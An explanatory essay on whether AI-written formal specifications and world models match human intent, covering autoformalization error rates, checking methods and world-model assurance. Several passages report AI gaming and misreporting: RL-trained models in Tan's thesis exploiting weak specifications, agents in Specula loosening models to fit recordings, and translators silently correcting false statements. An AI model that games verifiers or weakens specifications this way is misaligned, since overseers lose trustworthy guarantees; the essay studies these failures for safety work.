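A formal specification is *faithful* if it means the same as the requirement people had in mind. For programs, *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as faithful if it allows exactly the same outputs as the informal description for each valid input. A specification that allows extra outputs is too weak, and a wrong program can pass verification. If it instead rules out some outputs that the description allows, it is too strong, and a correct program may fail.

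A specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look for a problem. An overly strong specification usually makes the proof attempt fail, which leads people to look for the reason.

### Four kinds of mismatch

An AI may change the meaning of a statement when it formalizes it. Buzzard's post for the Xena Project gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed, but will not accept a proof of it. A mistake that made the theorem weaker but left it true would be harder to notice. If the Lean version had excluded 0 but covered only exponents divisible by 3, it would have been true and would have followed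 from the case *n* = 3, which mathematicians settled long before Wiles proved the full theorem.

An AI may also leave out a requirement. The specification for the water tank was that the level never passes 9. A controller that never opens the valve meets this specification, but the tank runs dry within 39 steps, because the level starts at or below 7.8 and falls by at least 0.2 at each step. Whoever wrote "never above 9" took it for granted that a tank should hold water. Adding "never below 1" excludes this controller. The original controller still passes if the level starts at 1 or more, because the level rises by at least 0.4 from 7 or below and cannot fall below 6.4 in one step from above 7.

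*SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct, contains a similar case. A specification recorded that the program returned a fallback message but not which one, so a program that returned the wrong text still passed. Three judges unanimously rejected 81 of 500 attempts for unfaithfulness alone.

A specification may contain an impossible assumption. Suppose somebody swaps the two limits on the tank's losses, so that each loss must be at least 0.6 and at most 0.2. No number satisfies both conditions. Any controller, even one that never closes the valve, can then be proved to keep the level below 9 whenever the losses meet the assumption. The proof is *vacuous*, meaning that it is valid but shows nothing useful, since an equally valid proof would show that the level does pass 9 under the same assumption.

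An AI may also correct an error in the original without telling the person who made it. Suppose someone reasons that if *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*, then *c* > *a*. A faithful translation of this mistake is a false formal statement. If the AI writes *a* > *c* instead, the statement is true, and a person who wanted to check their reasoning will wrongly believe that it passed. Similarly, if an engineer types 19 in a requirement where the limit should be 9, an AI that writes 9 without saying so may have guessed correctly, but the engineer still needs to know about the change.

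One translation can combine several of these faults. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave a translation model called Kimina the false claim that 3ˣ = 5 implies 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina declared *x* to be a natural number, which changed the meaning. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption became impossible and the false claim became provable. When the claim gave the correct value, Kimina declared *x* to be a real number.

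### How often AI translations are unfaithful

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a statement that compiles in Lean also means what its source means. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a search tool, a drafting tool and Lean's error messages translated 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation passed if it compiled and two AI judges from different companies each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Of the 227 translations, 198 (87.2%) compiled, but only 131 (57.7%) passed.

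AI judges make mistakes, so three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges had failed, without knowing the judges' grades. A majority of the reviewers found 54 unfaithful and the other 13 faithful. At least 27% of the translations that compiled were therefore wrong by human judgement. An expert also checked a sample of 70 translations that the judges had passed and found 67 faithful.

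Two of the confirmed errors had small causes. One theorem requires that every loop in a region can shrink to a point. The agent's version required only that some loop can, which is always true because a loop can stay at a single point. Another theorem concerns sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each member. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix met the agent's conditions and made its version of the theorem false. People can miss such errors too. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

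Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. About 95% of the models' translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, passed 83% of each model's statements. GPT-5.2 had scored 21% without tools. Two AI models other than the judge, one of them Opus 5.5, reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but failed. They attributed only 4 failures to the translator and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge or flaws in the textbook's wording. The newer models' true error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that passed. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 may also have seen the textbooks in training.

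Results are worse where a statement depends on many earlier definitions. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks. The best system translated 9.8% of theorem statements correctly, and the best result on the 700 items with the longest chains of definitions was 2.6%. The tests used open-weight models, which are weaker than the leading ones, and most of the failed translations did not compile. But a safety specification for a power grid would also rest on a long chain of definitions, most of which are not yet in any library.

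For software, Agarwal and colleagues set 581 tasks based on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. For each task, an AI agent had to write one condition that describes the valid inputs and another that describes the correct outputs, both for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The researchers then ran the conditions on the contest's own test cases and on "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs.

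A simplified task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or to return −1 if the number is absent. Here are four ways to get the specification wrong:

- It requires each number to be larger than the last, so it rejects valid lists with repeated numbers.
- It accepts unsorted lists.
- It does not allow the answer −1.
- It accepts any position where the number occurs. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0, but a program that returned 3 would pass.

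The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the tasks. The other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. They often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. These figures are probably too high, since the measured success rate fell steadily as Agarwal and colleagues added more tests.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for faulty C programs, which a faithful specification should reject. GPT-5.5 wrote syntactically valid specifications much more often than two other models, but only about a third of those specifications were faithful. Its overall success rate was only slightly higher than that of the other models.

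Silent correction needs a different test because it only appears when the input is wrong. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning and had an AI change each one slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate AI tried to prove or refute each translation. If it could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly corrected the step.

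The four systems specialised in translation all did this often. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did it more often than the other three on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less. The test cannot detect every fault. For example, a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

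AI systems also struggle to find all the errors in a translation. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents FaithAlign, a benchmark for which four experts compared 460 informal statements with their Lean versions and marked 4,982 links between corresponding phrases, including 750 defects. GPT-6 Astra judged whether a translation contained any defect with 93.1% accuracy (averaged over faithful and unfaithful items). But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. When it missed a defect, it had usually failed to locate the relevant phrase rather than misjudged it.

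Such an AI reviewer could therefore warn people that a specification is wrong, but they might fix the fault it found and leave another in place. Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from some items, so that nobody could tell whether the translation was faithful. GPT-6 Astra recognised this in only 28.2% of these cases. It usually made its own assumption and gave a definite answer.

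Unfaithful or partial translations have also appeared in large public releases. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

A more serious case was Meta's announcement in spring 2026 that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found basic errors, and one could not find any accurate statements in a book for which Meta had reported 56% of the target statements as done.

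### Why rewarding proofs makes it worse

If a stricter specification implies a looser one, any program that meets the first also meets the second. An AI that is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its work therefore never earns less by choosing the looser specification. The loosest specification is a statement that is always true, such as 0 = 0, which every program meets. Tolmach and Klaus point out that such an AI has an incentive to weaken the specification rather than find a bug in the program.

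Selection can have the same effect without any training. Suppose an AI drafts 100 specifications, of which 10 are too weak and 90 are faithful. It can prove all 10 weak ones but only 27 of the faithful ones, because those are harder to prove. If people keep only the specifications that come with a proof, 10 of the remaining 37 are too weak, so the share of weak specifications rises from 10% to 27%.

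Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows a related effect. Without any tools, their agent produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 9 failed the test of faithfulness. When it could see Lean's error messages and revise its work, 203 compiled and 76 of those failed. The messages helped raise the number of translations that passed from 45 to 127, but they contain no information about the intended meaning of the textbook's statements, so the agent could also remove an error by changing the statement.

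Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which Tegmark supervised, found that AI systems learn to exploit weak specifications during training. Tan trained open-source models to write verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The specifications came with the tasks, and the models earned a reward when the verifier accepted their programs. Training raised this verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%.

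Tan then found that the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order. Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models revise their programs after seeing the verifier's feedback. On the remaining tasks, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so the two results do not show how much of the first gain came from exploitation.

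The models in Tan's experiment could not alter the specifications, but an AI that also writes them has more ways to exploit the reward. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes how language models increasingly write the tests and scoring rules that developers use as training rewards. If a model leaves a requirement out of such a rule, the next model trained on it can earn full reward while ignoring that requirement.

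People can prevent some of this by locking the specification before the AI starts searching for a proof, as the Signal project did. The AI then cannot weaken the specification to make its task easier. But it can still do what Tan's models did and exploit a weakness that was already in the specification when people approved it.

### The argument that faithful translation is impossible in general

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that faithful translation by AI is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook:

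1. The textbook gives a polynomial with whole-number coefficients in the variables *n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. It defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which no natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ make the polynomial zero.
2. It defines *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.
3. If *N* exists, the remark is true and easy to translate. If the polynomial has a solution for every *n*, then *N* and *r* do not exist. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate the remark.
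4. A translator that is always right therefore has to decide, for every such polynomial, whether *N* exists.
5. For any computer program, there is a polynomial with nine *x* variables that has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*. So the translator would have to decide whether any given program stops on every input.

No program can do this. No program can solve the halting problem either, which asks whether a program stops on a particular input, but this task is harder. Even a machine that could look up the answer to every halting problem would fail. Bastounis and colleagues define *N* with increasingly complicated conditions to construct a series of problems that get harder without limit. A translator that was right about all of them would have to solve problems beyond every level of the series, which is what they mean by "harder than any computational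 problem".

They also show how a translator could make a mistake that goes unnoticed. The polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* is zero for every *n* when *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so *N* does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the remark even though no number meets the textbook's definition of *N*.

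The theorem applies only to a translator that must answer correctly for every possible text, either with a faithful translation or by stating that there is none. A translator that may answer "I don't know" is exempt, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would often have to give that answer. It is also debatable whether their example is about meaning, since a translator could write "if *N* exists, then…" and leave the hard question open. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the textbook took the existence of *N* for granted, so this version claims less than the original.

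The theorem shows that no program can decide, for every text, whether it has a faithful translation. The same limit applies to people, unless they can solve problems that no computer can. But the theorem implies very little about a particular specification, just as the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program stops. People can read the formal statement that the tank's level never exceeds 9, understand it, and notice that it would allow an empty tank. The theorem also doesn't show how often translators make mistakes on ordinary requirements.

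The paper's main practical example concerns a different kind of mismatch. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found steps where the two differ. At one point the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

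They accept that the Lean theorem is correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean code does not confirm every step of the paper, which matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper. In guaranteed-safe AI, people rely on the formal theorem itself, so they need it to state the right thing, but its proof does not have to match a written one.

Reading the statement can be a large task. Buzzard describes the company Axiom's recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated Lean definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the list's exceptional groups, and thought that by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved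 it.

Proving a statement is good evidence against errors that would make it false, such as leaving a group off the list, but not against errors that make it weaker, since a weaker statement is easier to prove. In a safety specification, the errors that weaken the statement are the ones that could let a dangerous system pass.

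## Methods for checking a specification against intent

No program can confirm that a specification matches what people want, because their intentions are not written down in a form the program can read. Lahiri (2026) concludes in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. Programs can still help by producing something easier to judge than the specification, such as a paraphrase or an example.

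Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers. Here are three possible specifications:

- *In order*: each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it.
- *Same values*: the output is in order, and a number occurs in it exactly when it occurs in the input.
- *Same counts*: the output is in order, and every number occurs in it exactly as often as in the input.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies *In order*, which is the gap that Tan's models exploited. *Same values* rules out that program but still allows one that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. *Same counts*, the repaired specification, allows only 1, 3, 3 for that input.

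### Reading by experts

An expert reads the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, and compares them with the requirement. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be *in order*, a careful reader may notice that it doesn't refer to the input, so it can't fully describe sorting. Reading can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

Expert reviewers can miss flaws in a specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements that occur in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", although an empty list always satisfies it. An automated test found the gap. In the same evaluation, automated tests also found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

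Leaving out a single word can make a formal specification differ from what was intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an algebra problem where the goal is to find a prime *p* with a certain property. The Lean version does not require *p* to be prime, so *p* = 1 satisfies it and the theorem is trivial.

### Translating back into ordinary language

Another method is to translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original requirement. The translator should not see the requirement first. A translator who knows that the function is meant to sort may describe *in order* as "returns the sorted list", which sounds correct. A more literal translation, "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it", makes it easier to notice that the output need not contain the same numbers as the input. The tool claimcheck hides the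 requirement from the language model doing the translation, as fernanda explains in *New open tool*, and then flags differences between the two texts. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that back-translation can make a wrong formal statement look consistent with its source.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automates the comparison between a formal rule and its English original. A language model formalizes a rule, translates it back into English, and formalizes that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are logically equivalent. The paper tests this method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The two versions were equivalent on the first attempt for between 45% and 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

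One of the researchers then judged 25 of the formalizations without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor errors. Failure was therefore often a false alarm, though the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

The round trip does not expose the gap in *in order*. The English translation omits the input, so the second formal version omits it too, and the two formal versions match.

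### Testing on examples

People can test a specification before anyone writes a program. They choose an input, then check that the specification accepts the correct output and rejects wrong ones. For the input 3, 1, 2, all three sorting specifications accept 1, 2, 3 and reject 3, 2, 1. *In order* also accepts the empty list, which exposes the missing requirement.

A program can generate wrong outputs by changing correct ones, but whether these expose a fault in the specification depends on the input. If the input is 3, 1, 2, *same values* rejects every output that differs from the correct 1, 2, 3 in a single number, so it seems complete. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the correct output is 1, 3, 3. Changing the middle number to 1 gives 1, 1, 3, which *same values* wrongly accepts. This fault shows up only when the input list has a repeated number.

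Even a large number of random examples can miss a rare fault. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that if a program fails on one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests miss the fault about 90% of the time. The same calculation applies to a specification that is wrong on one input in 10,000.

Another approach is to make sure the examples cover every stated requirement. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) has a language model record which requirements each test covers, so people can see which requirements have no test. This does not help with requirements that nobody wrote down.

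### Looking for a case that satisfies the assumptions

A person or a solver can rule out a vacuous proof by finding a concrete case that meets all of the specification's assumptions. If the water tank's two loss limits are swapped, the search for such a case fails immediately because no loss meets both limits.

This check detects contradictions but not omissions, so it does not expose the missing requirement in the sorting example. None of the three specifications assumes anything about the list, and each allows a correct output.

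Showing that a specification can be met for one input may not be enough, because it may be impossible to meet for others. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) describes a search function that must return a position between two given positions in a list. If these are 2 and 5, it can return 3 or 4, but if they are 2 and 3, no valid result exists. When a program calls the function with adjacent positions, the verifier Dafny assumes that a valid result exists anyway. It can then prove a plainly false claim, and by default it gives no warning. People therefore need to show that an acceptable output exists for every permitted input. A program that provably meets the specification shows this, because it produces such an output each time.

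### Proving expected consequences

People can check a specification by listing statements that should follow from it if it is right, then asking a prover to prove or refute them. For example, the output of sorting should have the same length as the input. This follows from *same counts*, but not from *in order*, which allows an empty output, or from *same values*, which allows 1, 3 as the output for 3, 1, 3.

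Another expected consequence is that each input has only one acceptable output. Again, only *same counts* passes. But a specification that required an empty output for every input would also pass, so people need to test several consequences.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, automated this method for mathematical statements. Their system introduces an error into a copy of the original statement, for example by dropping an assumption, and prompts a language model for statements that would distinguish the copy from the original. A prover then checks how these relate to the formal version in both directions, because a formal statement that is too strong still has all the expected consequences. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs, the system caught 89.6% of unfaithful formalizations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the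 unfaithful ones.

Mohammad and Sheikh treat two statements as equivalent if a prover can derive each from the other using known mathematics, but any two theorems meet this condition. Anyone who can prove Fermat's Last Theorem can "derive" it from 1 + 1 = 2 by ignoring the premise. The prover in the experiment had only 30 seconds for each question, which probably kept it from doing this with hard theorems, but a stronger prover could do it more often. The problem is smaller for program specifications, because the prover can compare which outputs they allow for each input.

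### Comparing independent versions

Two authors can independently write specifications from the same description. A prover then tries to show that both specifications accept exactly the same outputs for every input. Suppose the description is of a sorting program, and one author requires only that the output be in order, while the other requires only that it contain each item as many times as the input does. The proof attempt fails, and one counterexample is an empty output for the input 3, 1, 2, which only the first specification accepts. People then only have to decide whether that output is acceptable. If both authors require only that the output be in order, the specifications agree, and both still accept the empty output.

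The benchmark CLEVER uses this kind of comparison to grade AI systems. It has 161 programming problems, each with a description in English and a reference specification written by a person. The AI system writes its own specification from the description and must prove it equivalent to the reference.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 on all 161 problems. Over up to three runs, it wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 of them (98.8%), but proved equivalence for only 67 (41.6%). Sosso and colleagues give three reasons why equivalence to a reference is a poor measure:

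- **The reference may be wrong.** They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. Mistakes in using Lean accounted for 48 of the errors. For example, a person might write "*P* and *Q*" when they mean "if *P*, then *Q*".
- **The description may have several reasonable readings.** For 13 other problems, Claude's specification was defensible but differed from a sound reference. When they asked Claude for every admissible reading of 105 problems, only 15 of its 290 specifications matched the reference.
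- **The equivalence may be vacuous.** CLEVER asks for a proof that any program meeting one specification on all inputs also meets the other, and vice versa. If no program can meet either, this is true however different they are. Two of Claude's proofs succeeded in this way.

Claude judged whether its own specifications were valid, and Sosso and colleagues inspected the results, so the 98.8% figure is not an independent measurement. The evidence that the references were faulty is stronger, because the CLEVER team confirmed it. Two other AI systems, using GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, also found between them 77 of the 81 problems that Claude's runs had identified as having a faulty reference or supporting definition.

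Proving programs correct exposed only about half of these faults. For 34 of the faulty problems, Claude still wrote programs and proved that they met the specification. Comparing two specifications exposed more of the faults, though a failed comparison does not show which specification is wrong.

### Specifications derived from existing code

When a program already exists, software can generate the specification from it. The company Theorem did this in February 2026 for translation from Rocq to Lean, which are both proof assistants. *lf-lean* describes Theorem's tool, which reads a Rocq definition or statement and generates a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. An AI writes the translation and proves the theorem. People review the rules for generating theorems once, instead of reviewing a new specification for each translation.

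Theorem applied the tool to all 1,276 statements in a textbook on logic and programming. AI agents translated 97% of them, along with proofs, without human help. People solved six especially hard ones in about 15 hours, and the agents then completed the remaining 33.

Under the simplest definition of equivalence, all true statements are equivalent, so "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem's tool therefore requires the parts of a translation to correspond to the parts of the original. It also stops the AI from introducing contradictions when it fills in details that the source deliberately leaves open. Otherwise, if the source assumes that the real numbers exist without defining them, an AI could define them as an empty set and use the contradiction to prove anything.

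A derived specification inherits the faults of its source. If the old sorting program drops repeated numbers, the specification requires the new one to drop them as well. Such a specification can still be useful when people want to keep existing behaviour. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon replaced its authorization engine with a verified one that behaves the same way. When the developers add a feature, they can prove that the new specification is backward compatible before they verify the new code.

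Specifications can also be derived from tests, but they omit whatever the tests omit, and the translation can add new faults. *FVSpec* (2026) turns Python tests into Lean theorems. When the AI agent could not work out a function's return type, it used a type with only one possible value. Any two results were then equal, so a theorem that compared them was trivial.

An AI system with a new task may have no earlier program to copy. An existing power-grid controller could provide some requirements, but none for dangers that arise only because the new system can do more.

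### When the checker is another AI

AI can carry out every one of these checks. If it reports that *in order* accepts an empty output for the input 3, 1, 2, anyone can confirm the fault, but if it reports no faults, people have to rely on its ability and honesty. Keles makes a similar point about software, arguing that a person can review and understand a bug report, while a claim of formal verification depends on definitions and models that are hard to check.

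An AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the specification. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that language models sometimes leave out part of a requirement. A second copy of the same model may well overlook the same part. A model from another company is a better choice, but it may have learned from much of the same text. People can reduce the problem by writing examples and expected consequences before they see the AI's specification.

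False alarms become a larger share of the warnings as AI authors improve. Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge to check translations that compiled. For six systems, at least 78% of the translations it rejected had real translation errors. For two other systems, which probably made fewer errors, only 7% did. People who get mostly false alarms may stop investigating warnings.

### When the specification is too long or the goal is unsettled

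A specification may be too long for any one person to read in full. A team can divide it up, as one might with the 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project, but each reader may then miss a conflict between two parts. People can judge examples and expected consequences without reading everything, but these cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. A team that relies on them alone therefore has weaker evidence than one that has also read the whole text.

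Sometimes people have not decided what they want. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one 2, or 1, 3, 4, which removes both. Both are faithful readings of the request, and a proof cannot show which one is right.

A system called TiCoder looks for ambiguities by generating several candidate programs and finding inputs on which they disagree. The user then says which result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share who correctly judged AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short programming problems, for which the developers could easily recognise the right answer.

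Such questions are harder to answer about a power grid. If supply runs short, somebody has to decide which customers lose power first, and a hospital, a factory and a household may disagree even when they all fully understand the question.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved £18 million, originally meant for training specialised AI, into tools for modelling and verification. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann describes the tools ARIA hopes to see for working with specifications. Authoring tools would let people and AI move between informal descriptions, diagrams and formal text. Elicitation tools would help people express requirements when their knowledge is incomplete or spread across several groups. Auditing tools would search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and point people to the decisions they need to make.

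A separate part of the programme deals with disagreement among the people a system affects. It seeks ways for them to deliberate about acceptable risks, and mathematical methods for combining their preferences when those preferences are only partly known. The choice of method determines whose preferences count and how much. For example, a grid whose specification minimises the total number of households without power may cut off the same remote village in every shortage.

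## Whether an AI-written world model fits the world

The water tank can overflow despite a faithful specification and a valid proof if the world model is wrong. The proof assumes that the level falls by at least 0.2 per step when the valve is shut. Suppose that nobody modelled rain, which adds 0.5 per step. The real tank then violates the assumption, because its level can rise by up to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per step with the valve shut. A tank that starts at 7.8 can reach 9.3 on the fifth step, above the limit of 9.

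Adding rain to the model helps, but the proof then depends on an assumption about how hard it can rain. People could derive that assumption from a weather model, which would have its own assumptions. Eventually they have to rely on observations, which can refute a model but not prove it. A year of dry readings fits both a model without rain and one in which it rains once a decade.

### Six levels of world model

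Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table applies their levels to the tank.

| Level | World model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the AI's training data and design | An AI trained to run tanks |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next level |
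| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people test by checking that it takes scientists' own models seriously | Many theories of losses and rain, each with a probability |
| 3 | One or more causal models that experts have fully audited | A short program that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics | Limits on the losses derived from fluid mechanics |
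| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A guarantee that holds however hard it rains |

No controller that operates only the inlet valve could give the tank a level 5 guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with strong models of sensors and weaker models of people.

An AI could write a model for levels 2 to 4 as a probabilistic program. A few lines might state that each day is wet with probability 0.1, that rain on a wet day adds at most 0.5 per step, and that losses lie between 0.2 and 0.6. An engineer can read these lines and challenge the 0.1. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, adds that people can inspect and rerun such code without the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be making such programs predict accurately.

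Another approach is to have an AI learn probabilities for many theories at once. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory *T* after seeing data *D* is

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) × P(*T*).

Suppose the AI initially assigns probability 0.9 to the theory that it never rains on the tank, and 0.1 to the theory that each day is wet with probability 0.01. After 100 dry days, the rain theory still has a probability of about 4%. A method that kept only the best-fitting theory would have dropped the rain theory, but here the verifier still has to account for it.

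A theory that is not among the candidates has probability zero, however much data arrives. Calculating the probabilities exactly is also usually too slow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximations that improve with more computing, but these converge only on the right probabilities for the candidate theories, which may not include the true one. Some researchers doubt that this approach would do much better than ordinary neural networks in unfamiliar situations. If the learner initially favours the same patterns as a neural network, it will probably make the same mistakes.

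### The cost of a permissive model

A conservative over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, so a proof about the model also covers the real system.

A larger *M* is more likely to contain *R* but makes the proof harder. If the tank's model allows rain of up to 0.2 per step, the old argument still works with a limit of 8 instead of 7.8. From 7 or below, the level reaches at most 7 + 1 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 8, and with the valve shut it cannot rise. If the model allows even slightly more rain indefinitely, the level can keep rising with the valve shut until the tank overflows, so no controller that operates only this valve can be proved safe.

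The engineers could install a drain, or they could look for evidence that heavy rain never lasts long enough to matter, which requires knowledge of the weather. People cause a similar problem. If a model lets the tank's operator do anything, the operator could wedge the valve open, so the engineers can't use it to prove anything useful. Somebody has to know enough about operators to rule that out, or change the valve so that nobody can wedge it open.

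### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for errors in the model itself. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most *ε*, given that it has been right so far. The probability that it stays right for *n* steps is then at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

The proof applies as long as the model is right, so a property proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is 0.0001 and *n* is 10,000, this bound is about 37%. A controller that acts once a minute takes 10,000 steps in about a week. A 99% guarantee for that week would require an *ε* of about one in a million.

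The true probability may be much higher, because an error in the model need not lead to harm. But the guarantee depends on the condition "given that it has been right so far". If people know only that each step's overall error probability is at most *ε*, the guarantee weakens to 1 − *nε*, which is zero in this example.

People have to estimate *ε* from experience because no proof can supply it, and an estimate made in dry months is unreliable in wet ones.

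Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless people verify it again. Dividing the 10,000 steps into 100 periods gives a 99% guarantee for each period, but the guarantee for all of them together is still 37% unless people use the breaks to find and correct errors in the model.

### AI-written models of software

Software is a good place to test whether AI can write accurate models, because people can record exactly what a program does. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI systems model eleven pieces of real software in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system's state changes. The benchmark first checks each model's syntax and whether it runs. It then checks whether the model allows the steps recorded from the real software, which is called *conformance*, and whether it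 satisfies invariants, such as that two threads never hold the same lock at once.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reported in May 2026 that leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. When the benchmark's team asked Claude to model the database Etcd, it produced something close to the textbook version of Raft, the published method Etcd uses to keep its copies consistent. Its output had very little to do with how Etcd implements Raft.

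An AI-written model of ZooKeeper, another system that runs on several servers, had two faults. When a ZooKeeper server receives a new vote from another server, it replaces that server's old vote, but the model kept both. The model also rejected messages from a later election round. A real server accepts these after updating its own round number, which happens in every election. A safety proof based on this model would not cover those cases.

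A world model can also pass its invariants and still fit the system poorly. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) had four Claude models describe a lock from a real operating system. In the version by Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the four, no thread could ever take the lock. This version passed every invariant because two threads could never hold the lock at once. It matched only 6 of the 28 recorded steps, and the lock's state did not change in any of those 6.

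AI agents that can compare their models with recordings do far better. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five systems. An ordinary coding agent using Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 70% on conformance. The paper's tool, also called Specula, makes the agent test and repair its model repeatedly, and it reached 100% with the same AI model. Across 48 systems, Specula took a median of 3.7 hours and $57 per system to write the models and search them for bugs. Experts had needed months to write comparable models by hand.

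The agents sometimes cheated by loosening a model's rules until it fit the recordings. One such change would let a server vote for any candidate. Specula therefore also checks that the repaired model still obeys the protocol's invariants, which exposes many of these changes.

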